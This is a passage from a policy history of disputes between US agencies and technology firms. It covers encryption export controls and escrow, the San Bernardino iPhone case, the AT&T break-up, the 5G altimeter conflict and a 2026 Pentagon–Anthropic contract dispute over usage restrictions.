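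The export controls also affected what Americans could buy, because American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. A company could write a second, stronger version for the home market fairly cheaply, but marketing, supporting and maintaining both versions was expensive. Netscape offered two versions of its browser, and most Americans used the weaker one because it could be downloaded and was therefore much easier to get. Microsoft shipped one of its operating systems worldwide with a 40-bit module and left domestic customers to replace it themselves. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States. The FBI saw this as a benefit, while the committee counted it as a harm to the security of American businesses.

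Some companies went further than the rules required. One removed every cryptographic feature from a product, even those that only checked users' identities, for which the rules made an exception. Another was reluctant to build its software in separate modules, in case reviewers objected that a foreign customer could swap in stronger encryption. The licensing process encouraged this over-compliance because companies could not be sure what officials would allow. Officials decided case by case, did not always give reasons, and sometimes relied on classified information that the applicant could not see.

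The two sides disagreed about how often the government refused licences. National security officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, usually within weeks. Companies replied that officials had warned them informally which products would fail, so they never applied for those, and that the official figures left out the months of negotiation before an application was filed. Both accounts can be true, so the number of formal refusals is a very poor measure of the pressure on companies.

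Officials also had trouble learning what companies thought of them. They described their relations with the industry as fairly harmonious, but several companies told the committee, on condition of confidentiality, that they avoided open criticism because it might hurt their next licence application. Some military contractors kept quiet about their dislike of escrow for fear of losing Pentagon business. The committee did not survey the industry systematically, many firms did complain in public, and a few said they were comfortable with the system. There is decent evidence that some companies feared retaliation and were less candid with the agencies they depended on as a result, but the committee did not document a case in which an agency retaliated.

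None of this shows that companies hid security flaws. The licensing system gave the NSA a great deal of technical information, sometimes including a product's source code. The NSA also offered to discuss designs early and to sign confidentiality agreements, but it would not promise a licence in return. The committee warned that the government would lose much of this information if customers moved to foreign suppliers, who had no reason to show it their designs.

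### Commerce and the FBI pull apart

The committee reported in May 1996 that both sides' needs were legitimate and that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the drawbacks. It advised the government to experiment with escrow but not to promote it aggressively, since nobody had yet shown that it worked at scale, and to relax export controls gradually without abolishing them. Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing classified information. This undercut a common defence of the policy, that critics would change their minds if they knew what officials knew.

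In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, in a memorandum from the White House (1996). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), an interim rule dated 30 December, put it under the Commerce Department's control. Companies generally preferred Commerce, which had deadlines for its decisions and narrower grounds for refusing a licence. But Commerce applied special controls to encryption, and an accompanying executive order gave the Justice Department, the FBI's parent and one of the companies' toughest opponents, a vote in the interagency bodies that settled disputed licences.

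The new rules also used export licences to obtain commitments from companies. Companies could export products with key recovery, the new name for escrow, with keys of any length. They could export 56-bit products without key recovery for up to two years, but only if they committed to developing products that had it. The commitment was voluntary in the sense that no company had to export 56-bit software, but it was a condition of the licence, much as commitments later helped to end the 2026 export order on AI models.

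Officials in the administration still disagreed about encryption. In March 1997 William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export policy, told Congress that wide availability of strong commercial encryption was in the country's interest and "inevitable." He tied this to the growth of electronic networks (Reinsch, 1997, *Administration Encryption Policy*). In July the FBI director, Louis Freeh, told senators that encryption without timely police access was a growing threat to public safety, according to a news story that Olsen (1997) reposted to a mailing list. The story contrasted his position with that of Vice President Al Gore, who had long insisted that encryption inside the United States would stay unregulated.

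In September Freeh asked for such regulation. His proposal would have required every encryption product to include a way in for the government, though users could turn it off. The next day Reinsch told reporters, "What he proposed was not the administration's policy" (Pressman, 1997, *Clinton Administration Backs Away From FBI on Encryption*). Reinsch explained that the FBI director had a duty to tell Congress what law enforcement needed, which did not mean "he was speaking for everybody". That same day Litt, a Justice Department official, argued for key recovery before a House subcommittee (Litt, 1997, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption*).

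The officials knew each other's positions, so poor communication does not explain their disagreement. Commerce, Justice, the FBI and the NSA had all belonged to an interagency working group on encryption since early 1994, according to a White House statement. The president let them go on arguing in public, which fits Krasner's view that such conflicts last because the president allows them to. A software company could rely on Reinsch's assurance only to the extent that he was likely to win the argument. The campaign group EPIC, which published *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, obtained FBI documents that advocated a domestic ban on encryption without escrow, so a company had some grounds to doubt that a voluntary scheme would stay voluntary.

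Congress was also divided. Some members wanted to abolish the export controls, while Senator Dianne Feinstein wanted to go further than Freeh and stop users from turning off the government's access. In 1999, five House committees each rewrote the same encryption bill, and some of their versions contradicted each other.

The administration relented before Congress passed a law. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of almost any strength without key recovery, and the Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. By then a George Washington University study had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, including at least 167 products with strong encryption, according to the Congressional Research Service. Restricting American exports made less sense if customers could get similar products elsewhere. Clipper's special hardware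 also looked expensive compared with software. The companies had mostly outlasted the policy, and they soon began building strong encryption into ordinary products.

Blaze argues that the police managed well enough afterwards. In the latest official figures when he wrote, investigators had encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it had never stopped them from getting the evidence. These figures are good evidence against the worst predictions of the 1990s, but they may leave out cases in which investigators did not request a wiretap because they expected encryption to defeat it. They also cover only intercepted communications, while the FBI's next big fight was about data stored on a phone.

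### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI had a warrant and seized an iPhone that one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for work. It belonged to his employer, San Bernardino County, which agreed to the search. The phone had a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 federal prosecutors obtained a court order that required Apple to write software removing the limit on guesses. The judge issued the order without hearing from Apple first.

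Apple asked the court to cancel the order. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote in an open letter that the company had already given the FBI the data it held and made engineers available to advise investigators. But Cook refused to build a tool to defeat the phone's security, arguing that someone could use it on any number of other iPhones. The FBI's director, James Comey, answered that the bureau wanted help with one phone under a judge's supervision. Both sides agreed that Apple had helped, but they disagreed about whether a court could order a company to build something it did not already have.

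The FBI had a strong case in some respects. It had legal authority to search the phone, the user was dead, and the phone might have contained the names of accomplices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018), the phone turned out to hold only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

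In early March 2016, while the case was before the court, Defense Secretary Ash Carter told a security conference in San Francisco that the Pentagon depended on strong encryption and that he did not believe in back doors. He avoided taking a side in the San Bernardino case itself, but Apple could now point out that the head of the country's largest security department valued the encryption that the FBI wanted a way around. Apple did not have to give the Pentagon anything in return for this support for encryption.

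The court never ruled on Apple's objections. On 21 March, the day before a scheduled hearing, prosecutors announced that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they reported that the method had worked and asked the court to withdraw the order. In their original application, they had said that the help they needed "can only be provided by Apple" (quoted in Sanchez's commentary on the case).

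### What the Inspector General found

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, later worried that someone in the bureau had known how to open the phone all along and had kept quiet. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated and reported in *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) that it had found no evidence of this. The FBI could not open the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court, so their statements were accurate. But the statements were based on the belief that the FBI had searched everywhere for a solution, and it had not.

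The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit, which mainly worked on devices for criminal cases, was in charge of the phone. The Remote Operations Unit, in the same technical division, had tools and contractors for breaking into computers, mainly for national security work. Its chief knew that one contractor was almost 90% of the way to a method for opening this type of iPhone, and he told investigators that nobody had asked him.

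At a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court filing, he heard that the division wanted any solution from anyone. He then asked the contractor to finish the work but did not tell his colleagues. The contractor came forward with a solution on 16 March.

The cryptographic unit had looked for help informally. Its chief asked a senior engineer whether he had checked with "everybody", and the engineer said yes. The chief did not ask for a list, and by "everybody" he did not mean to include outside contractors. He recalled that the unit had told the people it asked that any evidence would probably end up in a criminal court. The Inspector General thought this could have discouraged them from mentioning classified methods. The chief of the other unit said that a long-standing "line in the sand" kept national security tools out of criminal cases, and the Inspector General traced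 the idea to a 2002 policy that required high-level approval for such use. The cryptographic unit's chief disagreed, saying it was only a preference.

This looks mostly like Allison's organizational process model, in which each office follows its own routine, but politics also played some part. The cryptographic unit's chief admitted he was frustrated that the case against Apple could not go on, and he had asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Hess described the phone as the "poster child" for the FBI's campaign about encryption. The Inspector General concluded that the chief may not have been interested in every possible solution, but did not find that the chief had known of a working method and hidden it.

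The FBI disputed that the delay mattered. It told the Inspector General that the contractor had developed the method on its own, as part of a larger project, and had volunteered it. The Inspector General considered this inconsistent with the testimony of the person who managed the relationship with the contractor, who said that the contractor had set the work aside until he called. If he is right, the last tenth of the work took about a month. Had the FBI asked in December, it might have been able to open the phone before anyone sued Apple, though this is an inference, because the contractor might have been busy with something else.

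Whichever account is correct, prosecutors asked a judge to impose an unusual duty on Apple without knowing that one of the FBI's contractors was close to making it unnecessary. Apple could not have known this either. A company that receives an urgent request from an agency normally has to trust the agency's claim that it has tried everything else. The Inspector General's 2018 report showed that an agency could make this claim sincerely and be wrong. This plausibly made companies more sceptical of later requests, but the report contains no evidence on that point. The FBI agreed with the Inspector General's recommendation to improve coordination and told him that it had replaced the leaders of the units involved.

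The FBI did not tell Apple how the method worked. Hess announced in April 2016 that the bureau had paid to use the method but had not bought enough technical detail to put it through the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. So after asking Apple for extensive help with a security problem, the FBI had nothing to share that would help the company fix the flaw.

Buying such methods is also a poor general solution for the police, because the contractor's technique worked on only one model of phone with one version of its software. In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr complained that Apple had given no substantive help with two iPhones belonging to the gunman who attacked a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Apple replied that it had handed over many gigabytes of data from its servers. The FBI got into the phones by itself after about four months, and this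 time found important evidence of the gunman's contacts with al-Qaeda. Apple's sharing of data it held and its refusal to break into its own phones are documented in both cases, so whether its help was "substantive" depends on whether investigators needed that data or access to the phones.

### The advice after Salt Typhoon

The FBI's position became more awkward in late 2024, when officials revealed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese government, had broken into several American telecom companies. The hackers stole records of customers' calls, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. A 1994 law requires telecom companies to build networks that police can tap, though the companies do not have to decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves. Critics of escrow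 had long warned that access built for investigators would attract spies. The Salt Typhoon breach only partly supports that warning, because officials did not publicly establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems.

In December 2024 officials from CISA and the FBI advised Americans to use encrypted messaging and calls. CISA then published guidance on 18 December advising senior officials and other likely targets to use apps with end-to-end encryption, such as Signal. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation have the keys, so the company that runs the app cannot read the messages even if a court orders it to.

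The FBI's official had recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, so this was not the reversal that many people took it for. The FBI uses that phrase for systems that a company can unlock when it receives a court order, and Signal cannot unlock its users' messages. The FBI and CISA gave similar advice about the Chinese hackers but still disagreed about police access to messages. A messaging company that followed CISA's advice would have built the kind of product that the FBI had complained about for a decade.

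In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecom companies, ruled that the 1994 law also required them to secure their networks against intruders. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling, citing in part the companies' agreement to strengthen their security voluntarily. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that nobody could enforce such promises. The agreement is documented, but most of the information about how much the companies have done comes from the companies themselves.

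In 2025 US officials sided with Apple against the British government. Early that year news outlets reported that Britain had secretly ordered the company to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users there. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand after American officials objected. She said the order would have exposed Americans' data and infringed their civil liberties. That autumn, however, the press reported a narrower British order.

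## Telecom: the break-up of AT&T and the 5G dispute with aviation regulators

In the encryption disputes, agencies mostly argued about what companies should put in their products. In two telecom disputes, agencies also needed information that only the companies had, so they had to ask the companies' engineers for help during the disputes. From 1974 to 1982, the Justice Department tried to break up AT&T, and toward the end the Pentagon tried to stop the break-up. Four decades later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold mobile carriers a band of radio frequencies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that the carriers' signals could endanger aircraft.

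### Justice sues and the Pentagon objects

In the 1970s, AT&T owned the local companies that served about 80% of American telephone subscribers, most of the long-distance network, a manufacturer called Western Electric, and Bell Labs. The Justice Department sued it under the antitrust laws in November 1974, alleging that AT&T and its subsidiaries had conspired to keep out rival carriers and equipment makers. The case led to the company's break-up nine years later (Congressional Research Service, 1984).

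Boiling (1983), an Army communications officer who plainly sympathised with the Pentagon's side, gives the most detailed account of it in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust*. He also gives the competitors' explanation of how AT&T could hurt them. Regulators let AT&T charge enough for ordinary telephone service to cover its costs and earn a set return. If AT&T recorded $10 of the cost of an office switchboard as a cost of telephone service, subscribers would pay that $10. AT&T could then collect the $10 again by selling the switchboard at the market price, whereas a rival manufacturer had no subscribers to charge.

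According to the Federal Judicial Center, AT&T had long argued that competition would push down the rates that paid for its subsidies and so make essential services more expensive. The Pentagon worried more about who would be responsible when a line failed. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled nuclear bombers and missiles, ran three separate command systems over circuits to every base where crews waited for launch orders. AT&T managed those circuits from end to end. After a break-up, a single circuit might run through one local company, a long-distance carrier and another local company, and each could blame the others for a fault.

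Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to the Attorney General on 21 February 1981, urging him not to accept any break-up that would disrupt the network. The letter did not reach William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, who was in charge of the case because the Attorney General and his deputy had both stepped aside over past ties to AT&T. Baxter learned of Weinberger's position from the Defense Secretary's testimony to a Senate committee. On 8 April Weinberger's deputy confirmed in writing that the Pentagon wanted the suit dropped. Baxter told reporters the next day that he would take this seriously but would not "fold up my tent", and admitted that he had not known of the February letter. He soon added that he thought the government could have both competition and a sound defence network.

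The Pentagon's communications agency tried to prove him wrong in a study dated 30 June 1981. Its staff argued that no contract could replace the planning AT&T did as a single company, and that a break-up would have a "lethal long-term effect" on the network. AT&T's lawyers then used the study in court as evidence against the government.

In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, the trial judge, Greene (1981), looked into how AT&T got the Pentagon's study. The Pentagon's staff had asked AT&T for help, held at least three meetings with its employees and taken away a "box full" of material. They let AT&T comment on the draft but showed it to no other private company. They then distributed 44 copies, including one to AT&T. The Justice Department, which was running the government's case, got its copy about a week later. Greene admitted the study as evidence because the Pentagon had held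 the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given independent work. He found that the Pentagon's lawyers had directly cooperated with the government's opponent and had gone beyond "the bounds of propriety", but he did not blame AT&T.

AT&T's behaviour fits the prediction that a company in a dispute will look for a friendly agency, although here the agency approached the company. AT&T gave the Pentagon a large amount of information. One Pentagon lawyer testified that no federal agency had understood the network until AT&T explained it for the study, though his assistant testified that the briefings had taught him very little. But nobody in the agency had the technical skill to check what AT&T provided, and AT&T stood to lose most of its assets if the government won. The lawsuit therefore led AT&T to tell the Pentagon more, but also gave the Pentagon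 good reason to doubt the information.

Justice had also sued AT&T in 1949, and in 1953 an earlier defense secretary had also written to the Attorney General asking him to drop the case. Greene later cited evidence that AT&T had drafted the letter. Justice and AT&T settled in 1956 without breaking up the company.

In 1981 the president could presumably have ended the argument between his departments. Litan, citing published accounts, writes that Ronald Reagan, his commerce secretary and Weinberger all regarded the AT&T monopoly as a national treasure. If those accounts are right, the case doesn't fit easily with Krasner's view of presidential control, because an assistant attorney general went ahead with the lawsuit despite Reagan's preference and the Pentagon's public opposition.

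### One sentence in the decree

AT&T and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 8 January 1982. AT&T would give up its 22 local companies, which held about three quarters of its assets. It would keep its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could enter the computer business, which the 1956 settlement had barred it from. Two days before the announcement, AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, had assured Weinberger that the agreement would provide for national security.

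A one-sentence provision in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) required the local companies to provide, through a central organisation, "a single point of contact" for coordinating them in national security matters and emergencies. It did not specify how many people the contact point would have, who would pay for it or whether it could give the companies orders.

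The Pentagon raised these gaps in April 1982, when the court invited public comment on the settlement. The Justice Department declined to address them on the grounds that the Pentagon was part of the plaintiff, the United States, but promised to work with it later. Judge Greene, whom the president could not dismiss, was more receptive to the Pentagon than Justice, a fellow executive department, had been. He called the contact point's resources, funding and authority legitimate concerns and said he would examine them when AT&T submitted its break-up plan.

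AT&T and the Pentagon had to work out the details, but Boiling reports that in the autumn of 1982 they were telling each other very little about the reorganisation, and that the Justice Department was monitoring their discussions. AT&T's planners came to a meeting to find out what the Pentagon expected but did not treat it as a mutual exchange. Boiling does not say that the monitoring caused their reticence, though that would be a natural result after a judge had publicly criticised the Pentagon's staff for being too close to the company.

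Weinberger wrote to Brown in October to ask for a briefing, and AT&T gave one at the Pentagon on 19 November. The AT&T executive presenting spent more time answering questions than briefing. According to one of his slides, the companies would do whatever the government wanted "if reasonably possible", and expected payment for unusual expenses.

These talks produced a contact point within a central organisation that the new regional telephone companies would own jointly. The contact point's staff ran an alert centre around the clock, linked to a similar centre in each local company. Contracts with the companies allowed the staff to commit people and equipment in an emergency and to require the companies to take part in exercises. The regional companies could not withdraw funding for the contact point, and the central organisation's chief executive set the minimum amount. The Pentagon asked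 for five further changes, and AT&T put them into a revised plan.

Competitors suspected another motive for the central organisation, which would have almost 9,000 employees and cost about $700 million a year. Most of its work had nothing to do with defence. Critics expected AT&T to use it to keep control of the companies it was giving up, so a computer industry association asked Greene to confine it to what national defence and emergencies required. Greene approved the plan in July 1983 without changing the organisation's size or scope, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

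The decree protected confidentiality less well. The Justice Department could inspect the companies' records to check compliance, and could pass what it found to anyone authorised in the executive branch, to the FCC, or to a court in a case involving the government. The sentence on the contact point did not restrict how officials could use what the companies told the contact point, so a company reporting something embarrassing would have had to rely on the discretion of whoever received the report.

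### NSTAC and the National Coordinating Center

The contact point covered only AT&T's former local companies, not AT&T's long-distance network, competitors such as MCI, or some 1,500 independent local companies. The Pentagon asked Congress for a law that would let the president require every carrier to cooperate in an emergency, and that would have the Attorney General confirm in advance that meetings between competitors did not break antitrust law. Congress did not pass it.

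Reagan instead used an executive order to create the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of up to 30 senior executives, on 13 September 1982, three weeks after the court entered the decree. NSTAC (2009) lists the break-up among the reasons for the committee's creation. At their first meeting that December, members began work on how competing companies and the government could act together in a crisis. In 1983 they recommended a permanent joint centre, and in 1984 Reagan set up the National Coordinating Center, where company and government representatives work together day to day.

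The centre's founders had nuclear war and natural disasters in mind, but its work grew well beyond these. In 1991 NSTAC set up an exchange in which company and government specialists compared notes on hackers who had broken into telephone networks and the weaknesses those hackers had exploited, information that companies have an obvious reason to hide. In 2000 the government made the coordinating centre the telecom industry's official body for sharing information about threats. By February 2008, 44 companies and 24 agencies relied on it, according to NSTAC. It moved from the Pentagon to the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and its functions are now part of CISA (NSTAC, 2023).

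It is harder to establish how well these arrangements worked, because most of the evidence comes from NSTAC. *20 Years of Serving the President* (2002), an NSTAC booklet, credits the centre's established relationships with helping to restore service quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also calls NSTAC one of the most successful public-private partnerships, which is not a neutral judgement. But after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, NSTAC's members concluded that the government needed to clarify who was responsible for what and to cut duplicated effort. The Salt Typhoon hackers also got into several carriers' networks despite these arrangements, as a senator pointed out at a U.S. Senate hearing.

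### Did the new bodies matter, or the defence contracts?

AT&T cooperated with the Pentagon for decades before NSTAC existed, and it had commercial reasons to continue. The Pentagon planned to spend about $89 billion on strategic telecommunications from 1983 to 1988, and AT&T, which had just lost its monopoly, would have to compete for much of that business. Several of NSTAC's later chairmen ran defence contractors such as Martin Marietta, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which hardly needed a committee to make them cooperate with the Pentagon.

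This explanation is weaker for the new local companies. Each was still a monopoly in its own area, so the Pentagon could not threaten to take its local business elsewhere. Boiling worried that the heads of these companies would gradually lose interest in defence, and Greene warned that future managers might be less careful than AT&T's had been. A court order and a protected budget probably influenced these companies more than the hope of another contract.

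The new bodies also solved a problem that contracts could not. A company willing to help in an emergency might still not know which competitor owned the other end of a broken circuit, or whether its lawyers would let it call that competitor. The coordinating centre put people from the competing companies in one room. The break-up also had an advantage that the Pentagon's study had played down, which was that competing carriers would build separate long-distance routes. Boiling thought the market might eventually give the Pentagon stronger communications than before.

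The contracts mainly explain why many companies wanted to cooperate, and the decree and the centre explain how they managed to do so after the break-up. It is hard to separate these explanations further, because the companies always had both the contracts and the arrangements for cooperating. The closest thing to a test is the centre's move out of the Pentagon in 2003. Companies kept taking part after the host was no longer their military customer, which suggests that they valued the arrangement for its own sake, although most of them still sold services to the government.

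### The C-band auction and the missing letter

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Pilots rely on it to land in fog, and warning systems use it to alert them when they are about to hit a hillside. Radio altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz (GHz). In 2020 the FCC decided to auction the frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, part of the C-band, for 5G mobile service.

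That left a gap of 220 megahertz, which the FCC judged sufficient. Interference is still possible across a gap, because a transmitter can leak energy outside its own band and a receiver with poor filters can pick up a strong signal from a neighbouring band. *Spectrum Management*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, uses 5G and altimeters to illustrate the problem.

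The FAA addressed its warning to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office through which federal agencies normally send their views on spectrum to the FCC. On 1 December 2020, a week before the auction, the head of the FAA and a senior Transportation Department official wrote to NTIA's acting chief. They cited laboratory tests in which 5G signals had degraded altimeters, one widely used model much more than the others. They also cited an October report in which the aviation standards group RTCA found the gap between the 5G and altimeter frequencies too small and thought that tens of thousands of aircraft might be at risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) asked for the FCC to postpone the auction, for the locations of the carriers' transmitters before they were switched on, and for NTIA to file the letter on the FCC's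 public docket.

NTIA never filed it, but the FCC still knew of the technical argument because the aviation industry had sent the commission the RTCA report in October. On 7 December a group of aviation organisations, including GAMA (2020), urged the FCC not to dismiss the report, and on the same day the chairman of the House transport committee, DeFazio (2020), asked it to postpone the auction. The docket lacked a formal statement that the government's aviation safety regulator wanted the auction stopped. Bidders could reasonably discount a complaint from aircraft makers, who did not want to pay for new altimeters, but discounting the regulator would have been riskier because it could restrict flights.

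The auction began on 8 December and raised about $81 billion, most of it from Verizon and AT&T (the successor of the company that Justice broke up). In their letter, the two officials had pointed to France, which was imposing restrictions after its own auction, and had warned that carriers might invest without knowing what limits would follow, which soon happened.

The FCC had a reasonable case too. It had adopted its rules months before RTCA published its report, and carriers in other countries were using similar frequencies without harming altimeters. American Action Forum's *Interagency Challenges to Allocating 5G Spectrum* describes the FAA's protest as one of several in which agencies went outside the normal process to stall FCC decisions. That description fits what followed, but in December 2020 the FAA had used the normal process, which failed to deliver its letter. The deeper problem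 was that nobody was responsible for settling the dispute. GAO reported in 2021 that there was no clear process for resolving spectrum disputes between agencies.

### Why the carriers limited themselves

The FAA has no authority over telephone towers, but in late 2021 it used its authority over aircraft to put indirect pressure on the carriers. In November it warned that it might have to restrict flights, and AT&T and Verizon put off their 5G launch from 5 December to 5 January 2022. In December the FAA issued directives that barred pilots from landings and manoeuvres that relied on altimeters wherever it gave notice of possible 5G interference. In its directive for helicopters, the FAA (2021) noted that the carriers could start in 46 markets.

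On 2 January the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon refused the Transportation Department's request for a second delay. The next day they accepted a two-week delay, after the department agreed not to ask for another unless a new safety problem appeared. Shortly before the new date, airlines warned of mass cancellations. On 18 January AT&T and Verizon agreed to leave towers near certain airports switched off temporarily, and they launched 5G everywhere else on the 19th.

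The carriers called these steps voluntary, and legally they were, because the FCC had already licensed them to transmit. TV Tech's *New Report Urges Reform of Spectrum-Allocation Process*, which covers *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation* (2023) by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes the carriers as postponing the launch to keep planes from being grounded across the country. If a carrier had insisted on its right to transmit, pictures of stranded passengers would have spoiled the launch of a very expensive network. The carriers gave up little by comparison. President Biden said more than 90% of the towers could still start on schedule.

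The carriers also gave the FAA the data it had requested in the December 2020 letter. On 28 January 2022 the FAA announced that AT&T and Verizon had provided more precise locations for their transmitters, and that its engineers had used these to draw smaller protected areas around airports. This let the carriers switch on more towers, a direct reward for sharing safety information. The FAA also could not fine a carrier for anything the data revealed, so in the disclosure inequality the benefit was high and the expected penalty close to zero. But a map of towers is not embarrassing to disclose, so this was an easy test of the carriers' candour.

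At a hearing in early 2022, covered in Next TV's *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues*, lawmakers from both parties called the poor communication among the FCC, the FAA and NTIA embarrassing and inexcusable. Committee leaders also accused the carriers and the FCC of putting profit before safety. In 2022 GAO counted 14 recommendations on spectrum planning and coordination from two of its recent reports that the agencies had generally accepted but not yet carried out. In August of that year the FCC and NTIA signed a new agreement on how to coordinate.

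The carriers' promises continued after the emergency. In June 2022 they agreed to keep some limits for another year while airlines fitted filters or new altimeters, and in 2023 they and other carriers accepted longer-lasting limits. According to NTIA (2025), these include caps on stray emissions and coordination by location, under a voluntary agreement that expires on 1 January 2028.

The carriers have not explained why they kept their promises, but judging from the terms, several things probably made it easy. Each promise had an end date. Airlines were refitting their aircraft, so the carriers could see that the limits were becoming unnecessary. The FAA knew where the towers were, which made breaking a promise risky, and it could restrict flights again. The carriers will also want more spectrum, and the next band up is even closer to the frequencies altimeters use.

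### A channel built in advance and one built in a hurry

In the AT&T case, the government had almost two years between the settlement and the break-up. The Pentagon used that time to specify what it needed, and a judge was ready to ask whether those needs had been met. In the C-band case, the FAA had thirteen months between its letter and the launch, but most of the bargaining took place in the last eleven weeks, under threat of cancelled flights.

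The FAA had an official channel, NTIA, with decades of practice, but its warning got no further than that. The Pentagon's first letter in 1981 also failed to reach the right person. The Pentagon recovered because it had other ways to be heard, first in the Senate and then before Greene, who had to approve the settlement and could insist on answers. The FAA had nobody comparable to appeal to until it threatened to restrict flights. A planned channel seems to need a recipient with the power to decide, or at least a duty to reply.

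Under the hurried arrangement, the carriers supplied exactly the data the FAA needed, within weeks and without a court order, and accepted limits stricter than the FCC's rules. Anthropic's commitments of June 2026, which helped to end an export order, were the same type of arrangement. But a promise made to end one emergency usually covers only that emergency. The carriers' data concerned towers and altimeters. By contrast, the coordinating centre that Reagan set up for nuclear war was still available when companies needed somewhere to discuss hackers.

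The late bargaining also hurt carriers and airlines, which had not made the mistake. Carriers had paid for frequencies they could not fully use, and airlines had to refit aircraft on a tight schedule. NTIA has started earlier on the next part of the C-band. By August 2025 it had spent a year working with other agencies and altimeter manufacturers so that airlines can get new altimeters before carriers start transmitting there. It also warned that the present limits may have to continue after 2028 to protect the altimeters already in use.

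## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the two court rulings

The Pentagon had more direct power over Anthropic than the FAA had over the carriers, because it was Anthropic's customer. In the winter of 2025–26 it demanded that Anthropic drop its last safety restrictions on military use of its models, and Anthropic refused. The dispute led to two court rulings with nearly opposite conclusions about the same few days in February and March 2026.

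The fullest account of those days is Judge Rita Lin's final ruling of 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favour, but the government did not dispute most of the events she describes.

### A contract with two exclusions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

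Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff typed into Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

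From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law did not protect Americans enough. On 15 January he wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A safety tester would want this same information, which Anthropic was explaining to a customer during a contract dispute. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

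### The ultimatum

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies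 to supply what national defence needs.

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in another post. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence.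 The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI the same day.

Some agencies cut off access to Claude within hours. For a few days the government behaved much like Allison's single rational actor, because the president had told agencies what to do.

Michael documented the risk afterwards in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

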